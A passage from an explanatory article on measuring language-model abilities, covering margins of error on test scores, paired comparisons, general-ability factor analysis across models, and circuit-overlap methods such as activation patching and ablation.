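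The choice of measure affects whether Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model appears to have improved more in science or in programming. It gained 15.1 points in science and 10.9 in programming, but its relative gain was slightly larger in programming (36.7%, compared with 35.4%). The science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored 17.6 points above that level and the trained model 32.7, a relative gain of 86%. If the developer's own fully trained Qwen3-14B serves as the ceiling, the model achieved 67% of the possible gain in science and 21% in programming. In healthcare, the fully trained Qwen3-14B scored lower than the base model, so no meaningful share can be calculated.

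Gain in points is the best default, provided the scores before and after training appear next to it. Adding the share of the possible gain is useful when the ceiling is well above the floor.

### The margin of error of a test score

A test contains only some of the problems that its makers could have written. A model with the same ability would get a somewhat different score on another set of similar problems. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For n unrelated problems and one attempt at each, it is

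standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers. The true score usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. For a model that gets half the problems right, the standard error is 9.1 points on a 30-problem test such as AIME, so the margin of error is about 18 points either way. On a 500-problem test it is 2.2 points, for a margin of about 4.4.

Many researchers have the model attempt each AIME problem 16 times and average the results. This reduces the random variation in the model's answers but doesn't provide any new problems. Suppose the model solves half of the 30 problems on 90% of attempts and the other half on 10%. With k attempts at each problem, the squared standard error is

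(variance between problems) / n + (variance between attempts) / (n × k)

The variance between problems is 0.16, because each success rate is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, and the variance between attempts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With one attempt per problem, the standard error is 9.1 points. With 16 attempts it is 7.4, and with unlimited attempts it would still be 7.3. Treating the 480 attempts as 480 separate problems would give 2.3 points, less than a third of the correct 7.4.

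Hu and colleagues ran two small competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 16 times each and counted every attempt as a separate observation. This makes their significance tests too sensitive on both. It also gives AIME's 30 problems almost as much weight in the mathematics average as the 500 problems in MATH-500.

#### Pairing the answers

Comparing two models problem by problem can be far more precise than comparing their overall scores, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. Suppose a model improves from 60% to 65% on 500 problems. If we treat the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the 5-point gain could easily be chance.

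Now suppose we match the answers and find that the model gained 50 problems it used to get wrong and lost 25 it used to get right. If g is the share gained and l the share lost, the standard error of the difference is

√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

This gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The experimenter doesn't need to collect extra data, only to save the result for each problem.

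Pairing helps more when the two sets of answers agree more closely. In this example, their correlation is about 0.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing and reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in this example would be 2.6 points.

Pairing is also the simplest way to compare a trained copy with a control copy. Both started from the same base model, so its score cancels when we subtract one gain from the other. If the base model scored 50%, the rota copy 68% and the geography copy 56%, the gains are 18 and 6 points, and their difference is 68 − 56 = 12 points. The experimenter can therefore compare the two copies' answers problem by problem, and an error in the base model's score will not affect the result.

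#### Variation between runs

A model that chooses its words partly at random gives different answers on different runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al.) found that changing only the random seed could move a model's score on small mathematics tests by 5 to 15 points. Many published gains are no larger than that. Averaging over many runs removes most of this variation.

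Testing a model repeatedly does not remove the variation between training runs. Two copies that train on the same problems in a different order can end up with different abilities, and testing one a hundred times doesn't show what the other can do. A single training run therefore supports a claim only about the model it produced. To make a claim about the general effect of training on rotas, the experimenter needs several training runs and has to calculate the margin of error from the differences between them.

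### What counts as one observation

Hu and colleagues' comparison of 18 released models shows how much this choice matters. They tested whether each model's accuracy had changed, separately for the domains it was trained on and for the others. Of the 36 changes, 31 were statistically significant. Outside the training domains, 10 models got significantly worse and 6 got significantly better.

Each test treats the problems as the observations, so it shows whether one model's score changed by more than the choice of problems would explain. It can't show that reinforcement learning generally produces narrow gains, because the observations for that claim are the models, and there are only 18 of them.

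We treat each model as one observation, subtract its gain elsewhere from its gain in its training domains, and average the 18 differences. For model 9, a chat model called Thespis, the paper gives the difference as −2.13, but the changes are −26.01 in its training domains and −4.73 elsewhere, so the difference should be −21.28. The published average uses the correct value.

| Calculation | Average difference | Standard error | Average divided by standard error (t) |
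|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 6.1 points | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| With the misprint for model 9 | 7.1 points | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Without the model with the largest difference | 3.3 points | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Averaging models with the same base model first | 5.0 points | 5.3 | 1.0 |

With 18 models, t has to reach about 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −2.4 to 14.5 points, so the data are consistent with either a large advantage for the training domains or none. Using log odds ratios instead of points gives a t of 1.7, which is also not significant.

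Five of the models share one base model and three share another. If a base model has trouble with a test's answer format, all the models built from it may show the same misleading gain. The last row therefore counts each base model once, which leaves 12 observations, though several of these still come from the same developers.

#### The cells of a transfer matrix

A matrix with k domains has k × (k − 1) cells in which the training and test domains differ. The six domains in Cheng and colleagues' study give 30 such cells, but these come from only six training runs at each model size and are not independent results. If one copy learns to write overlong answers, all five of its scores in other domains may fall together. If the grader misreads the answers on one test, the error affects that test's whole column. Studies that compare every pair of languages or tasks have the same problem, because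 each language or task appears in many pairs.

This matters most for claims about a pattern across the matrix, such as that skills transfer better between similar domains. One test is to shuffle the domain names in the table of similarities and count how often the shuffled table fits the transfer scores as well as the real one. Six domains have 720 possible orders, but the three in Hu and colleagues' training experiment have only six. With three domains, a random order would have at least a one-in-six chance of matching even a perfect fit, so this test can't give a significant result.

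#### Claims about domains that nobody tested

When a claim goes beyond the tested domains, for example that training on rotas improves reasoning "in other subjects", each domain counts as one observation. In the transfer matrix, training on rotas added 12 points on seating plans, 11 on timetables and 1 on shift swaps, compared with the control. The average is 8 points, but with only three domains the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 23. Adding thousands of seating plans would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between domains.

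Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured these sources of variation for language models that answered questions in several languages. They estimated how much the choice of questions affected the score with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and records how much the score changes. To measure the effect of the seed, they collected five answers to each question.

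| Source of variation | Typical size for four models, in points |
|---|---|
| Different languages | 5.1 to 12.0 |
| Different questions in the same language | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Different seeds | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The differences between languages were at least four times as large as the other two sources combined. These are differences in scores between languages, so the exact ratios may not hold for gains or for subjects such as law and mathematics. But a margin of error that reflects only the questions and seeds is likely to be much too small for a claim about domains in general. It is safer to name the tested domains and limit the claim to them, unless there are enough domains to estimate how much they vary.

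The bootstrap also has to keep measurements of the same item together. Igoe and colleagues showed their models up to 16 pieces of evidence about each hypothesis and recorded the stated probability after each one. Because the probabilities in each such series concern the same hypothesis, the researchers drew whole hypotheses with all their evidence, not single pieces. Similarly, someone with 16 attempts at every AIME problem should draw problems and keep each problem's attempts together.

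### Gains and losses that cancel out

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual results change. If a model scores 60% on 500 problems before and after training, it may have given the same answers both times, or it may now fail 100 problems it used to solve and solve 100 it used to fail. In the second case, the training clearly affected how the model handles the domain.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted both kinds of change for almost 30 pairs of models, before and after various kinds of training. On multiple-choice tests, some answers change only because the model is guessing. If a model guesses at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of problems that should go from right to wrong by luck is

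(1 − score before) / (k − 1) × (1 − score after)

If a score on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, luck should turn 0.2 / 3 × 0.3 = 2% of answers from right to wrong. A model that lost 10% of the problems and gained none would have lost 8% after the correction. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not match their formula. Luck should also turn 2% of answers from wrong to right, so guessing inflates gains and losses equally and does not change the difference between them.

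When base models learned from worked reasoning or by reinforcement learning, Harmon and colleagues generally found large gains in mathematics and logic and few losses overall. Losses were moderate on general knowledge and high on questions about culture. An average over all subjects could have shown an improvement and hidden these losses. However, a model can lose answers without losing knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, lost answers in every category, mostly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

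The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options, but a model that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time. A more direct control is to run the base model twice and count how many answers change. In the AIME example, where the model solves each problem on either 90% or 10% of attempts, 9% of the answers would go from right to wrong between two runs without any training. Only losses above that level are evidence that training had an effect.

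### Misreading the results

To claim that a skill transfers better to one domain than to another, an experimenter has to test the difference between the two gains directly. Researchers often check which gain is statistically significant instead, which can suggest a difference that the data don't support. Suppose a model gains 6 points on seating plans and 3 on timetables, each with a standard error of 2.5. The seating gain is significant and the timetable gain is not, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is no evidence that they differ.

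The lack of a statistically significant gain does not by itself show that there was no transfer. Suppose a model gains 1 point on a 500-problem test, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. If the experimenter decided beforehand that only gains of 5 points or more matter, she can conclude that the training produced no gain of that size on problems like these. If the same proportion of answers changed on a 30-problem test, the interval around a 1-point gain would run from about −10 to 12 points, and she could not rule out a gain of 5 points or more.

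For the same reason, the copy that Hu and colleagues trained on knowledge problems may have improved slightly, even though they found no significant gain. Their other two copies declined significantly, which is stronger evidence against a gain, although each result comes from a single training run.

Choosing what to report after seeing the scores makes random error look like a gain. If an experimenter saves 10 equally good versions of a model during training, and their scores have independent random errors of 2 points, the highest-scoring version will look about 3 points better than it is. The same happens when someone runs 10 tests and reports the one with the largest gain. Igoe and colleagues avoided this problem when they held an area of biology out of training. They chose which saved version to use by its results on separate problems from the two training areas, so the held-out area did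 not influence the choice.

A large matrix produces false positives even if the experimenter reports everything. With 30 cells and a 5% significance level, an average of 1.5 results would be significant even if nothing transferred. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%. Holm's method corrects for this using each result's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05 / 30, the next below 0.05 / 29, and so on. Once one fails, it and all the larger ones count as not significant. The method works even when the cells are related, but it makes small gains hard to detect. It is often better to name one or two comparisons in advance as the main test and use the rest of the matrix as a source of ideas for later experiments.

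### How many problems and training runs are enough

An experimenter can calculate the necessary size of a test before training anything. She first has to choose the smallest gain worth detecting, and then estimate how often the trained copy and the control copy will disagree, meaning that exactly one of them is right. If D is the share of problems on which they disagree and G is the gain, both written as decimals, she needs

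n = 7.84 × (D − G²) / G²

problems. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the 5% significance level. The table assumes that the copies disagree on 20% of the problems. The last column shows how many problems each copy would need without pairing, if the control copy scores 50%.

| Gain to detect | Problems needed with pairing | Problems needed without pairing |
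|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 380 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,560 |
| 3 points | 1,730 | 4,350 |
| 2 points | 3,910 | 9,790 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many problems. A 30-problem test is too small for most purposes. If two copies disagree on 20% of the problems, that is only six problems, and all six would have to favor the trained copy for the result to be significant.

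These figures cover only the choice of problems, so they are sufficient for comparing two particular copies. For a claim about the effect of training on rotas, the experimenter has to add the variation between training runs. If s is the typical variation between runs in points, and she trains r rota copies and r control copies, the squared standard error is approximately

2 × s² / r + 10,000 × (D − G²) / n

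Suppose s is 2 points, which she would have to check with a few trial runs. With 620 problems and one run of each copy, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the chance of detecting a 5-point gain falls from 80% to about 32%. Using 1,000 problems and seven runs of each copy brings that chance back to 80%. With 1,000 problems but only three runs of each copy, the smallest gain she could reliably detect is about 6 points, and adding more problems could not lower that below 4.6.

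## Inferring a general ability from correlations across models

Training experiments take many runs, and outsiders can't retrain the leading companies' private models. Test scores are much easier to get, so some researchers look for a general ability in the scores of existing models. They borrow the method from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities.

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g or general intelligence, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. He also distinguishes the claim that scores follow this statistical pattern from the claim that a single ability causes it.

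### A correlation table worked by hand

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when models that score above average on one test also tend to score above average on the other. The correlations below are invented.

| | Programming | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Programming | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Law | | | 0.42 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce such a table. If there is only one factor, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. We can therefore calculate the loading of mathematics from three of the correlations:

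(loading of mathematics)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

The loading is 0.9. Dividing the top row of the table by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for programming, 0.7 for law and 0.6 for medicine. We haven't yet used the correlations of medicine with programming and law, so they can serve as a check. The factor predicts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which match the table. If law and medicine had correlated at 0.70 instead, the extra 0.28 would suggest that they share another factor, such as memory for professional facts.

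Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (its variation across models) that the factor explains. The average share here is 57.5%. Principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, gives 67% for the same table because it also counts some of the variation specific to each test. Other researchers report a factor's share of the common variance, which is the variance that all the extracted factors explain together. If only one factor is extracted, that share is always 100%. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

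Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps only those that explain more variance than expected in random data of the same size.

### What the studies found

In an early study of 29 language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this three-factor solution did not meet the usual standards of fit, as one would expect with so few models.

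Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort tests into the categories that psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the data did not fit those categories. They settled on a general factor that loaded on every test and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They preferred to describe the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence.

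The table compares these studies with four from 2026, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
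| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The research group Epoch AI found a smaller share, about half of all variance, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores from the models with the most similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were. A much weaker component, barely distinguishable from noise, was higher for models that did relatively well on tests of working with software and relatively poorly on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Five versions of Anthropic's Claude scored highest on it and five OpenAI models scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

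Studies disagree more about the other factors. Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's data, five in Kearns's, and up to three components in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). But nearly all the studies found that scores rise and fall together. This rules out one of the extreme hypotheses that *AI Cartography* (2026) describes, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. It doesn't establish the opposite extreme, that they all measure the same one.

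### Correlations without a common skill

A simpler explanation is that developers usually train larger models on more mathematics, law and medicine, so scores in all three can rise even if the model learns each subject separately. Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age. So a share of 90% for language models doesn't mean that they are more general than people.

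An older theory from psychology explains how correlations could arise even among models of the same size and age. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental units. In a language model, these units might be facts, word meanings and short procedures.

Suppose there are 100 such units, and a model's score on a test is the total strength of the units the test uses. The mathematics test uses 81 of them at random, programming 64, law 49 and medicine 36. Mathematics and programming will share about 52 units by chance, and the correlation between their scores will be

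shared units / √(units in one test × units in the other) = 51.84 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72

This is the same correlation as in the table, and the other five pairs match too. The one-factor solution fits perfectly, although no single ability exists.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, and the lesson teaches her new words. In the simplest case, each of two abilities ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus m times the level of the other. If the levels they would have reached alone are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at

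2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55. Something similar could happen in a language model if learning to follow long sentences helps it learn more from legal texts, and legal texts in turn give it practice with long sentences.

A table of correlations can't show which of the three theories is right, but the theories make different predictions about training. If one ability causes all the scores, training that strengthens it should raise scores in all four subjects. In Thomson's theory, mathematics training should help with law only to the extent that it strengthens units that law also uses. Under mutualism, a gain in mathematics should make law easier to learn later.

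### What a common factor can predict

Defenders of a general factor can reply that it is useful whatever its cause, because it predicts how a model will do on tests it hasn't taken. Zhu checked this using four tests that imitate paid work, such as handling bank customers' requests. He predicted models' scores on each of the four from their scores on the other eleven tests. The average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models, compared with 46% for release date and size. With linear methods, using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

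Kearns's results also suggest that the scores contain more information than model size alone. He held out each of his 19 tests in turn and predicted the highest fifth of its scores. On every test, predictions based on scores on the other tests had smaller errors than predictions based on the number of parameters.

This is a good reason to use an average score to choose among similar models, but it doesn't favor a single ability over Thomson's theory or mutualism, which predict the same correlations. The prediction may also fail for a model trained differently from those in the sample. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low on Epoch's general index despite being very capable in its own field.

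### How the sample can mislead

Language models are not independent of one another as people in a psychological study are, because thousands of the models on a public leaderboard may be modified copies of a few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept 4,395. Copies make the results look more precise than they are, but they don't always make the general factor look larger. When Zhu kept only one version of each base model, the largest factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

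Developers also prepare their models for the same well-known tests. If several companies work separately on mathematics, coding and science, and the richest ones do the most work on all three, the scores will correlate without any transfer between subjects. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one, in which a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. It treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Unequal preparation can also lower correlations. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave all their models practice on each test, the models' rankings became more similar across tests.

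Tests that have become too easy also lower correlations. Suppose recent models all score between 94% and 98% on a 100-question test. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so much of the difference between the models is due to chance, and the test will correlate weakly with other tests.

This could explain part of a decline that Krakauer reports. On four tests, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released after September 2024. He suggests that the newer models had begun to specialize, but acknowledges that there were only four of them. Scores on some of the tests were also already close to the maximum.

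Krakauer also removed the largest component from a set of five tests and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. He took the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialization masked by the general factor. But removing the largest component from any five equally correlated tests leaves correlations of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, so the average is about what the calculation would produce anyway. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting, such as two difficult tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, which still correlated at 0.59, although 19 models are too few to be confident about it.

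Even with perfect data, factor analysis explains differences between models, not how any one model works. Skills can correlate across models without sharing a mechanism, just as expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better stereos even though the two work separately. Conversely, a general reasoning skill could be essential to every answer and still produce no correlation if every model had it to exactly the same degree.

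### Accounting for compute

It is more informative to ask how strongly scores correlate among models trained with similar amounts of computation. If x and y are the scores and z is the logarithm of the computation, the correlation that remains is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

In the invented table, mathematics and law correlate at 0.63. If their correlations with computation are 0.80 and 0.75, controlling for computation reduces the 0.63 to 0.08, so computation explains nearly all of the relationship. If their correlations with computation are 0.60 and 0.50, the remaining correlation is 0.48.

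Kearns similarly adjusted for the number of parameters, and the average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is substantial, but the amount of training text may explain some of it. A model trained on ten times as much text as another with the same number of parameters uses far more computation.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. His evidence is that the dominant factor, with its 72% share, split into two factors with shares of 41% and 36% when he included model size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped growth with size. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have caused the split, and the comparison doesn't show that the general factor was only a stand-in for size.

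Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so other researchers adjust for release date instead. The adjustment reduced the largest component's share of all variance from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data, and the largest factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's. Zhu's 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so his data are consistent with no drop.

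For 58 models whose computation was known, Zhu found that the factor's share fell by 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and by 9.3 points after adjusting for both date and computation. Adjusting for more variables can produce a smaller drop because a factor's share rises when the other factors shrink proportionally more. The average remaining correlation is easier to interpret, and researchers should report it alongside the share.

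Adjusting for computation can also hide a general skill. If larger models do better because they have more of that skill, subtracting the effect of size will remove much of the variation in it. A cleaner test would be to train many small models with the same amount of computation and vary the amounts of mathematics and law in their training text independently. If their mathematics and law scores still correlated, neither computation nor the mixture of subjects could explain the correlation.

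### Uneven profiles

If a single ability determined scores, the same model would lead on every test, apart from chance. Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, provides a recent counterexample. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable scores 167. Test difficulty can't explain this reversal, because both models face the same tests. However, the three-point gap is small, and without a margin of error it is weak evidence.

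Comparing one developer's success rates on different tasks is less informative than it looks. According to estimates OpenAI published in November 2026, its agents completed, without human help, 79% of research tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). These figures cover OpenAI's agents in general from August 1 to October 18, so they don't describe a single model.

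The 54-point gap is evidence that success on one kind of research task does not reliably predict success on another. It is weak evidence against a general ability, because writing that code may be harder. OpenAI's researchers also chose the agents' tasks, and may have chosen more ambitious ones in some areas than in others.

OpenAI already groups tasks by how long they would take a person. In October, its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Comparing writing the code with watching the training runs within one of these groups would remove some of the difference in difficulty. Giving the same tasks to another company's agents would help more. If those agents did better at writing the code than at watching the training runs, difficulty alone could not explain both results.

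## Measuring whether two tasks use the same internal components

To find out whether a model solves rotas and seating plans with the same internal components, a researcher has to identify the components of that model that each task depends on and compare them. Test scores can't show this, even if they cover many models. The answer can change with the choice of components, the method of ranking them and the standard of comparison.

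### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, a head might bring information about Ana to a later "she". The layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. The block has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the list by producing a single number.

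Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers, each with 24 attention heads and one MLP block. A circuit can be a set of these 700 large components or a set of the 229,376 neurons in the MLP blocks.

### Finding the parts a task depends on

The usual method starts with two prompts that differ in one relevant detail. For example, in the original rota puzzle about Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, one clue is that Ana works earlier in the week than Ben, and the solution is that Cara works on Monday. If we change only that clue, so that Ana works earlier than Cara, then Ben works on Monday instead. The researcher asks the model who works on Monday and measures how much more likely it is to answer "Cara" than "Ben", usually as the difference between their log probabilities.

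She runs both prompts and saves the output of every part. She then reruns the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. If the preference for "Cara" drops sharply, the answer depends on something this head carries. Researchers call this method activation patching.

The method can only find parts whose activity differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the text is a rota would produce the same output for both prompts, so swapping its output would have no effect, even if the model couldn't solve the puzzle without it. The choice of prompts therefore determines which parts of a skill the researcher finds.

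Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, which means 700 runs per pair of prompts for the large components of Llama-3.2-3B and over 200,000 for its neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Here a is the part's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the altered prompt, and M is the model's preference for the original answer. The gradient, ∂M/∂a, is the rate at which M changes for a small change in a. If a neuron's output falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2. A head's output is a list of numbers, so the researcher does this for each number and adds the results. According to *AtP* (2024), the whole calculation takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

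The formula assumes that M changes in a straight line as the part's output changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the swap. They correct for it by adding a term for curvature, which for a single neuron is

½ × h × (a′ − a)²

where h is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If h is 0.6 in the example, the correction is +0.675 and the effect is about −0.5, less than half the first estimate. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.56. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

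Such errors are common enough to matter. An early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about double their size. But the errors tend to be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the older model GPT-2 in which four components account for 80% of the total error. A sensible compromise is to estimate every effect by attribution patching and then measure a limited number of them exactly.

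### How much overlap to expect by chance

After ranking the parts for each task, the researcher keeps the top fraction, such as 10%, and calculates the Jaccard overlap. Suppose the rota and seating circuits each contain 70 parts and share 40. Together they contain 70 + 70 − 40 = 100 different parts, so the overlap is 40/100 = 0.40.

Two circuits will share some parts even if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose a model has N parts and each circuit is a random selection of a fraction p of them. A given part has a probability of p × p of being in both, so the circuits share about p²N parts. Their sizes add up to 2pN, which counts the shared parts twice, so together they contain 2pN − p²N different parts. The expected overlap is therefore approximately

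p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

| Fraction of parts kept | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.0050 |
| 0.1% | 0.00050 |

An overlap of 0.05 is what chance would produce between two sets that each contain 10% of a model's heads, but it is 100 times the chance level for two sets that each contain 0.1% of its neurons.

The overlap also varies from one random draw to another. Two random sets of 70 parts from Llama-3.2-3B would share seven on average and seldom more than 12. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) explains how to calculate the exact probability of a given overlap from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. But a tiny probability is evidence only against both circuits being random draws from the whole model, which was already implausible.

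This comparison is weak because some kinds of components appear in almost every circuit. MLP blocks make up 4% of Llama-3.2-3B's components, but they can make up 41% of a circuit. Two circuits that each contain all 28 MLP blocks and a random 42 of the 672 heads would share the 28 blocks and two or three heads, for an overlap of 0.28. This is more than five times the chance level in the table, even though the choice of heads has nothing to do with either task. A fairer comparison randomly draws the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks as the real circuits contain.

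The researcher also needs to know how much overlap she could reasonably expect. She can split the rota prompts into two halves, find a circuit for each, and measure how much the two circuits overlap. If they overlap by 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between rotas and seating plans is almost as high as it could be. If they overlap by 0.95, the same 0.55 suggests a real difference between the tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made this comparison for one of its models and found that circuits from halves of the same task overlapped at least as much as circuits from different tasks. With many tasks, she can also shuffle the domain labels and check whether tasks with the same label still overlap more than others, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did for sets of neurons.

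### Switching the parts off

Overlap shows that the same components rank highly for both tasks, but not that both tasks depend on them. A stronger test is to ablate the components found for one task and measure how much performance on the other drops. The invented figures below are for a model that answers questions about rotas, seating plans and capital cities.

| Parts switched off | Rotas | Seating plans | Capital cities |
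|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Random parts, equal in number | 74% | 70% | 85% |
| Rota circuit | 25% | 30% | 82% |
| Capitals circuit | 73% | 69% | 20% |

Removing the rota circuit lowers the score by 49 points on rotas, 40 on seating plans and only 3 on capital cities, compared with switching off random parts. Rotas and seating plans therefore depend on some of the same parts, and the model can name capitals without them. If the score on capitals had also fallen to 30%, the circuit might contain parts that the model needs for any task, such as those that turn its internal activity into words. Only a third task that doesn't require the skill can distinguish these cases.

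The random parts should match the circuit in number, type and approximate position in the network, and the researcher should try several sets. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared five selected heads with ten random sets of five from the same half of the model. Switching off the random sets changed the model's behavior by an average of −0.03 to +0.02, while switching off the selected heads changed it by −0.31 to −0.83.

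There are also several ways to switch a part off. Setting its output to zero is simple, but the part may never output zero in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than from losing the part. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is less disruptive. Both are worth trying.

The opposite test keeps a circuit and replaces the activity of everything else with its activity on an altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is 1 if the model prefers the right answer as strongly as before, and 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that one circuit passing this test on two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism.

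A search for a single circuit, using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the search on the mixture had combined two sets of components into one circuit.

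Overlap can also be a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that kept the logic but changed details such as the sentence structure or the number of people. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did.

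### Six tasks in five models

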